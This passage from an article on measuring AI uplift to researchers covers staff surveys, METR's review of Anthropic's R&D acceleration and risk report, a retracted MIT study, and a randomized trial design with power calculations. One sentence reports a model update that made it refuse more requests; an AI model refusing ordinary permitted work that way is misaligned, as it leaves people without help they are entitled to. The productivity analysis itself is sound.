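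People led 74% of the company's work. If everything Claude led was extra work, and as valuable as the rest, the company got 100 ÷ 74 = 1.35 times as much done. If Claude took over work that people would otherwise have led, and they did nothing useful with the time they saved, the gain was zero. But Claude also helps with the work that people lead, which could make the true gain larger than either figure. An estimate based on who led the work could therefore be too high or too low. A comment on Redwood Research's blog makes a broader objection, that the share of work done by AI doesn't reflect how having AI changes what work a company does.

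### Asking researchers how much faster they are

Surveys ask people directly for the missing comparison. Between February and April 2026, METR surveyed 349 technical workers, including 87 software engineers, 71 researchers, 129 academics and doctoral students, and 48 founders and managers. It asked them one question about how much faster AI made their tasks and three about value, such as how many copies of themselves, working without AI, their team would need to hire to replace them.

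The median answer was 3-fold for speed and between 1.4-fold and 2-fold for value. METR expected a gap because of "Cadillac tasks", which AI makes much faster but add little value. In its example, an academic spends a tenth of the week building a small website that would have taken 30 times as long by hand. Her speed gain for the week is 0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 30 = 3.9-fold, even if the website adds little value.

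On one of the value questions, people estimated a 1.3-fold gain for March 2025, 2-fold for March 2026, and 2.5-fold for March 2027. They recalled the 2025 figure from memory and predicted the 2027 one, so the estimates aren't a measured trend.

METR warns that the answers may be too high. Only about 2% of the people it emailed responded, and those who did may have had unusual views about AI. METR's own staff reported the smallest gains of any group, perhaps because they knew from its first trial how much people can overestimate the speedup from AI. METR also examined seven people who had claimed at least a tenfold gain on two or more value questions. It could inspect public work by two of them, and was confident that both had overstated the gain.

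Anthropic's staff surveys have been smaller. Those in the system cards for Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.6 each had fewer than 20 respondents, and the one for Mythos was a poll of 130 people. In May, METR (2026) reviewed the staff survey in Anthropic's February risk report and concluded that it provided little evidence about the level of risk, partly because of the survey's small size and the way it framed its questions.

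Redwood Research's *If Mythos actually made Anthropic employees 4x more productive* doubts the fourfold gain that Anthropic's staff reported and disputes how much such a gain would speed up progress. Anthropic estimated that doubling the overall pace of progress would take an uplift roughly ten times larger, or about 40-fold. Redwood guesses that 5-fold would be enough, if that meant everyone worked five times as fast. A perfectly accurate survey wouldn't settle the disagreement, because progress also depends on computing power and on how much faster research goes when only the people speed up.

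### METR's eleven weeks at Anthropic

The best evidence so far avoids that conversion by measuring the models themselves. For METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), a small team spent eleven weeks with internal data and interviewed about 15 employees. The team used Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), scores have grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95% interval 1.5 to 2.8).

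Other ways of analysing the scores give results from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other developers' models gives 1.4. The result also depends on models that outsiders can't test. Mowshowitz (2026) points out in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* that someone who looked only at Anthropic's released models could see one jump, at Mythos, and otherwise no change in pace.

METR guesses that AI accounts for about 80% of the acceleration. If so, 0.72 of the 0.9 increase comes from AI, and the pace would otherwise have been about 1.18 times the old one. AI would then make progress about 1.6 times as fast (1.9 ÷ 1.18). This estimate is relative to the help AI already gave before October 2025, not to work without AI.

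The 80% is a judgement, since other things changed at the same time. METR is confident that faster growth in computing power doesn't explain the acceleration (Lorica, 2026, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*). New training methods are harder to rule out. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* found that the best score on its index began to grow almost twice as fast in April 2024, around when companies turned to reasoning models and reinforcement learning. Coding agents were doing little of the companies' work then, so the pace can nearly double without them.

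Readers can't fully check METR's reasoning because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, to avoid helping competitors. METR's access still revealed that Anthropic's estimate was closer to 2 than the public documents had made clear. In August, Anthropic told the public that AI was speeding up its research significantly, "but not yet by a factor of 2". The private version put the central estimate just below 2 and called it plausible that the true figure was higher, according to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026). METR calculated 1.97 from one of the indicators in that version. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the catastrophic risk from the company's July models was low, but thought the models might already have crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold.

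### The materials laboratory that nobody could check

A randomized rollout would deal with many of these problems, but only if outsiders could confirm it had happened. In November 2024, Aidan Toner-Rodgers, an economics doctoral student at MIT, released *Artificial Intelligence, Scientific Discovery, and Product Innovation*. The paper described an unnamed American company that had given 1,018 materials scientists an AI tool for designing new compounds, with teams getting access in random order. The paper claimed that scientists with the tool discovered 44% more materials and filed 39% more patents, and that product innovation rose by 17%. It also claimed that the best scientists nearly doubled their output, while the bottom third gained little.

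The study seemed to have what the AI companies' figures lack. Random timing would have removed the selection bias that affects most workplace data, and the results covered outcomes from discoveries to products, not just activity. Its explanation, that strong scientists were better at picking out the AI's good suggestions, was also plausible. Two prominent MIT economists, Daron Acemoglu and David Autor, praised the paper publicly. Companies often insist on anonymity, so it didn't seem strange that nobody else could see the data.

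In January 2025, a computer scientist with experience in materials research raised doubts about the paper with Acemoglu and Autor, who alerted MIT. In May, MIT announced that it had no confidence in the "provenance, reliability or validity of the data" and asked for the paper's withdrawal. It cited student privacy and didn't publish the findings of its review, so the public still doesn't know exactly what was wrong. The reported gains are not evidence that AI helps researchers or that it doesn't.

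Experts could judge the paper's design and statistics, but not whether the records behind them were real. Anthropic's figures have had more outside scrutiny, because METR's staff saw internal data and could say where they disagreed. That access doesn't cover everything in the company's share filing. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that no regulator has ruled on its accuracy, and outsiders would still have to ask the company what counts as a "contribution".

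## What would a study that separates these effects look like?

The MIT student's paper described a strong design, but nobody outside could confirm that the trial had taken place. A better study has to be open to outside checking and has to separate the assistant's own effect from the effects of colleagues' access, team composition and practice. None of the trials described so far does all of this, but a firm with a few hundred experts could run one that does.

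Suppose a firm has 240 experts, 60 in each of four specialties, who work in teams of four on month-long projects. It wants to know whether to buy an AI assistant for everyone.

### A six-month trial

The firm first recruits everyone and tests their skill with and without AI. It then sets the start dates by lottery. In each specialty, 25 people get the assistant in the second month, 10 get it in the fourth, and 25 wait until the trial is over.

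Every month, the firm randomly assigns people to new teams in the proportions below, with one person from each specialty on each team. To let their practice build up without interruption, people who get the assistant keep it until the last month, when everyone works without it.

| Month | People with AI | Teams with no AI | Half-equipped teams | Fully equipped teams |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |
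| 2 and 3 | 100 | 30 | 10 | 20 |
| 4 and 5 | 140 | 20 | 10 | 30 |
| 6 | 0 | 60 | 0 | 0 |

Each step rules out a rival explanation but leaves an assumption that the trial can't fully test.

| Step | What it rules out | What it still assumes |
|---|---|---|
| Recruit everyone before revealing start dates | People joining or refusing because of their assignment | Those who refuse altogether would benefit about as much as those who join |
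| Test skill with and without AI | Chance differences in ability between the groups | The tests measure skills that real projects need |
| Draw teams by lot, and redraw them monthly | Strong people gathering in AI teams | New teams respond to AI as established teams would |
| Vary the number of users per team | Confusing colleagues' access with a person's own | Only the share of users matters, and effects stay inside the team |
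| Draw start dates by lot | Confusing practice with the keenness of early adopters | Starting in month 4 is like starting in month 2 |
| Fix the model version | Confusing practice with a better model | People don't use newer models elsewhere |
| Log all AI use | Hidden use by people without access | The logs catch personal accounts and phones |
| Hide from graders who had AI | Graders favouring or marking down AI users | The writing style doesn't give it away |
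| End with a month without AI | Confusing lost skill with a growing benefit | One month is long enough for the loss to show |

An outside organization should run the random assignment and keep a copy of the records. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* recommends publishing the software, the random seed and the name of whoever made the assignments. It ranks a study that an independent party has verified above one that only shares its data.

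The early tests matter because random assignment can still produce unequal groups. *Too Late to Prune* (2026) describes a trial with 150 randomly formed teams of Chinese students. The teams that had AI throughout the process happened to score lower on emotional stability. Because the researchers had measured this trait, they could show that adjusting for it and nine others didn't reduce the estimated effect.

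Flipping a separate coin for each person would be simpler, but it would produce few teams in which everyone or no one has AI. In principle, this lottery can identify every spillover effect, as *Identification and Estimation of Spillover Effects in Randomized Experiments* (2017) argues, because every combination of users has some chance of occurring. But all four members of a team would get AI only one time in 16. Among 60 teams, about four would have AI for everyone and about four would have none, compared with 20 to 30 of each in this design.

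### What practitioners ran into

Paskov and colleagues approached 53 experts for their interview study, and 16 agreed to talk in July and August 2025. The studies the interviewees discussed had a median of 110 participants, so a trial with 240 experts would be larger than most of them. Only one interviewee worked for an AI company.

The interviewees worried about spillovers and contamination. One expected more cheating than in a drug trial, where patients in the comparison group would struggle to get the drug. Suggested remedies include blocking websites, lending out restricted laptops, and offering an amnesty after the study so people can admit breaking the rules.

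Some interviewees would also remove rule-breakers from the data. This could reintroduce selection bias, because the people who cheat may be the ones who need the assistant most. Paying people for good results doesn't solve the problem either, since it gives those without AI more reason to cheat. The guidelines recommend reporting the effect of being offered the assistant first, then using records of actual use for a secondary estimate.

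Participants' skill with AI also varies and keeps changing. Interviewees suggested measuring it, offering training, or balancing it across groups. The hypothetical firm could balance it by running its lottery separately for people with high and low scores on the test with AI.

Paskov and colleagues list nine challenges and consider only one, changes to the model during a study, to be specific to language models. One interviewee's team found that a model had begun refusing more requests and that the earlier version was no longer available. If an update reaches everyone at once, the comparison remains fair but measures the effect of a changing product. If it reaches some users before others, users no longer all get the same treatment. The firm therefore needs its supplier to guarantee one version for six months.

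To set the baseline, the firm must decide whether people waiting for the new AI tools may use last year's tools or none, and report that choice with the result.

Experts will know whether they have an AI assistant. According to the guidelines, those without one may try harder to prove themselves, which shrinks the measured effect, or become discouraged, which inflates it. Grading can still be blind, and it should cover quality as well as speed, because some developers told METR that their finished work differed between AI and no-AI tasks, for instance in how much documentation or testing they added.

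### The regression

The main analysis uses each person's graded work from months 2 to 5:

output = month level + β·A + σ·S + θ·A·S + π·M + γ·X + λ·X̄ + team error + personal error

A is 1 for people with the assistant and 0 for the rest. S is the share of their teammates who have it, and M is the number of months they have already had it. X is a person's test score from before the trial, and X̄ is their teammates' average score.

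| Coefficient | Effect |
|---|---|
| β | Direct effect on a new user whose teammates have no AI, D(0) |
| σ | Spillover effect on people without AI, S(0) |
| σ + θ | Spillover effect on people with AI, S(1) |
| β + σ + θ | Whole-team effect when everyone is a new user, W |
| π | Practice effect, per month |
| λ | Effect of having stronger teammates |

In the half-equipped teams from the earlier example, two-thirds of a non-user's teammates had AI, which lowered the non-user's output by 1 point, so σ is −1.5. Users' output fell from 13 to 12 as the share of their teammates with AI rose from one-third to all. That is the same slope, so θ is 0. Extending the line back to a user with no equipped teammates gives 13.5, compared with 10 in teams without AI, so β is 3.5.

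The regression therefore recovers the true direct effect of 3.5, whereas comparing users with non-users in half-equipped teams gave 4. This relies on the assumption that spillovers change linearly with the number of users, which the firm can't check without teams that have one or three users. The whole-team effect, 3.5 − 1.5 = 2, doesn't depend on that assumption because the firm can compare fully equipped teams with unequipped ones directly.

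In months 4 and 5, some users have had the assistant for two months longer than others. Both groups use the same model in the same month, and a lottery decided who started first, so π measures the effect of practice rather than the effect of the date or a newer model. After three months of use, the whole-team effect is β + σ + θ + 3π.

Baird and colleagues show that this kind of regression is valid if average output depends on how many colleagues have access, not on which ones. The margins of error must allow for teammates sharing a project and for the same person appearing in several months. Baird and colleagues also note that people may be more likely to take up a treatment when others around them have it. Usage logs would show whether θ partly reflects this.

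A trial can vary saturation and still fail to measure the whole-group effect directly. Jiang, Imai and Malani (2020) give formulas and software for planning such trials in *Statistical Inference and Power Analysis for Direct and Spillover Effects*. Their example is a trial of health insurance in 436 Indian villages, which offered enrolment to 50%, 70% or 90% of households. Because no village was at 0% or 100%, the trial couldn't directly compare offering insurance to everyone with offering it to no one. They also point out that an average direct effect across all villages depends on how many villages were assigned each share, so the firm should report the direct effect at each level of access.

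The sixth month needs a separate comparison between people who had the assistant for four months and people who never had it. Wiles, Krayer and colleagues show why in *Generative AI and the Temporary Upskilling of Knowledge Workers*, a trial with 573 consultants. Consultants with ChatGPT did better at data science tasks outside their own skills, but there was no evidence that they answered technical questions any better afterwards without it.

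The timing of the test also matters. Contractor and Reyes (2026), in *Experimental Evidence on the Learning Impact of Generative AI*, tested students right after an assignment and again a week later. The gains lasted for students who had used AI as a tutor but faded for those who had it write for them. The firm should therefore test people at the start and end of the final month.

### How many teams?

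For a comparison of fully equipped teams with unequipped ones, the earlier formula for precision gives

teams per arm = 2 × (2.8 ÷ d)²

where d is the smallest effect worth detecting, in standard deviations of team scores. If d is 0.3, each arm needs about 174 teams. With four people per team, that is nearly 1,400 experts. *Too Late to Prune* had about 30 teams per condition, enough to reliably detect only an effect of about 0.74.

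Adjusting for members' scores from before the trial reduces the required number. If those scores have a correlation of r with their team's result, the adjustment multiplies the number by 1 − r². A correlation of 0.7 cuts it from 174 to 89.

Repeating the trial over four months also reduces the number of teams needed each month, because each month produces a new set of teams. But the same people keep returning, and some are better or worse than their early tests suggested, so the months aren't fully independent. If these lasting differences account for a fifth of the remaining variation, the trial needs 89 × (1 + 3 × 0.2) ÷ 4 ≈ 36 teams per arm each month.

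| Design | Teams per arm, each month |
|---|---|
| One month, no earlier scores | 174 |
| One month, adjusted for earlier scores | 89 |
| Four months, adjusted, no other lasting differences | 22 |
| Four months, adjusted, with lasting differences | 36 |

The firm has an average of 25 teams per arm each month. It could reliably detect an effect of about 0.3 standard deviations in the third case and about 0.35 in the fourth.

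Each extra month would help less than the last. Running the study for eight months instead of four would reduce the number of teams needed only from 36 to 27, and it would give people more time to carry AI-assisted work from one team to the next. A non-user who spends March with two users may take their templates to an unequipped team in April. If unequipped teams pick up a third of the benefit, a true effect of 0.3 would be measured as 0.2, and detecting 0.2 takes 2.25 times as many teams. By the start of month 5, about 59 of the 100 people still waiting would never have shared a team with a user. Comparing them with the other 41 would give some idea of how much carries over.

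Following the guidelines would make the trial larger. They recommend treating a new claim about AI as established only if its p-value is below 0.005, instead of the usual 0.05, because early studies in a young field set precedents and researchers have many ways to analyse their data. This changes the 2.8 in the formula to 3.65, which raises the basic requirement from 174 to 296 teams per arm. The guidelines allow a looser threshold for direct replications and for preregistered trials with more than 1,000 people per group. By their estimate, testing whether AI helps some people more than others takes about four times the sample needed for the main effect, which is more than this firm has.

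The strict threshold makes sense for a general scientific claim, but less sense for a firm choosing software or a government looking for early signs of danger, because missing a real effect may be worse for them than a false alarm. The guidelines partly allow for this by labelling weaker results "suggestive" instead of discarding them. According to the guidelines, nobody has yet tested whether following all 33 recommendations improves research.

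Better statistical methods might recover some precision. *Robust Signal Maximization in Spillover Experiments* (2026) chooses the treatment assignment and analysis method together, and finds large gains over a saturation design in the setting of an earlier experiment.

### Cheaper designs

The guidelines suggest that a sound result should fit into one sentence that names the people, the kind of access, the size of the effect, the comparison and the period. Many firms can't reorganize their staff every month, but simpler trials can also meet that standard for a narrower claim.

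The best design is a phased rollout in random order. *Generative AI in Action* (2026) reports that Alibaba gave an assistant to a random subset of 5,940 new customer-service agents for four weeks, then gave it to all of them the day after the trial ended. The comparison group's only disadvantage was a short wait. Because Alibaba randomized individuals, its trial measures the direct effect over four weeks. A firm that randomized the order of whole teams could instead measure the whole-team effect, but only until the last team got access. One expert interviewed by Paskov and colleagues considers phased rollouts underused, since companies often can't give everyone a new tool at once.

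The next option is the short, well-paid trial that METR proposed. At the $150 an hour of METR's first experiment, paying 60 experts for a 40-hour week would cost $360,000. Such a trial can measure how AI affects a week of the experts' own work, but not the effects of practice or lost skill.

A fixed-task trial stops people from withholding tasks, but its result depends on which tasks the researchers choose. *Faster, Higher, Stronger?* (Klier, 2026) reports a trial with 128 employees of an industrial company. AI made people faster at all three tasks. It improved quality when they packaged or created knowledge, but lowered it when they acquired knowledge. A trial with only one of these tasks could have found either a gain or a loss in quality, depending on the task.

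Observational studies come last because people or firms choose when to adopt AI, but some are much better than others. In *Artificial Intelligence in the Firm*, Chen and Stratton (2026) compared 718 firms that adopted coding tools at different times. Comparing whole firms helps because it includes spillovers between colleagues. They found that coding productivity rose, but the gains didn't fully carry through to software output. With agents, reviews took longer and more changes needed revision. Early adopters may still have been growing or reorganizing in other ways.

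*Adoption of Generative AI in the Workplace* (Counts, 2026) is weaker evidence of what a licence does. Activity in programs such as Word rose by 21.2%, but only among people who had used the AI more than 100 times in the 20 weeks after adopting it. People who found it useless would have dropped out of that group, and busy people would have been more likely to reach 100 uses. If these users would have become 10% more active anyway, the AI raised their activity by only about 10%. A study of this kind should report a range based on stated assumptions about selection, as TFD did for METR's missing tasks.

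### Objections to running such trials

The most obvious objection is that models change faster than researchers can study them. By the time the firm has planned a six-month trial, run it and graded the work, its supplier may have released several new versions. One practitioner told Paskov and colleagues that reviewers ask why a study didn't use some other model, as if researchers could rerun it like a benchmark, without recruiting new people.

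This is a serious problem for anyone deciding whether to release a particular model. Paskov and colleagues suggest combining trials with forecasts and scenario analysis when the question changes faster than a study can answer it. A firm has more reason to wait for a study's results, because some of them may still apply after the model is replaced. For example, if AI-written work overloads reviewers or people lose skills without practice, a new version won't necessarily fix either problem. Staggering the upgrade at random would also let the firm measure how much the new version adds.

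Another objection is that forbidding AI creates an artificial comparison. One developer told METR that working without AI felt "like trying to get across the city walking" after getting used to taking an Uber. A firm choosing a new assistant can avoid this problem by letting the comparison group keep its current tools. This is closer to the real choice and gives people less reason to refuse. But it can't show the total value of AI, and neither can a ban, which measures what experienced users lose without it. The final month without AI is also a ban, so the firm should keep it short and report how many people drop out.

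Finally, teams drawn by lot may not behave like real ones. *Individual and Collective Performance Deteriorate in a New Team* (2022) studied tournament players of the video game *CS:GO* and found that both individuals and teams performed worse after players changed teams. In the firm's trial, every team is new each month, so if this penalty is the same with and without AI, it cancels out of the comparison.

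The penalty for working in a new team doesn't cancel out if AI changes its size. An assistant might supply background knowledge that long-standing colleagues already share, in which case the trial would overstate its benefit to established teams. This matters less in consulting firms, which form new teams for each project. Other firms could leave some existing teams intact and randomly give half of them the assistant. If AI helps these teams about as much as it helps the new ones, the objection is much weaker, although ruling out a modest difference would require many intact teams.
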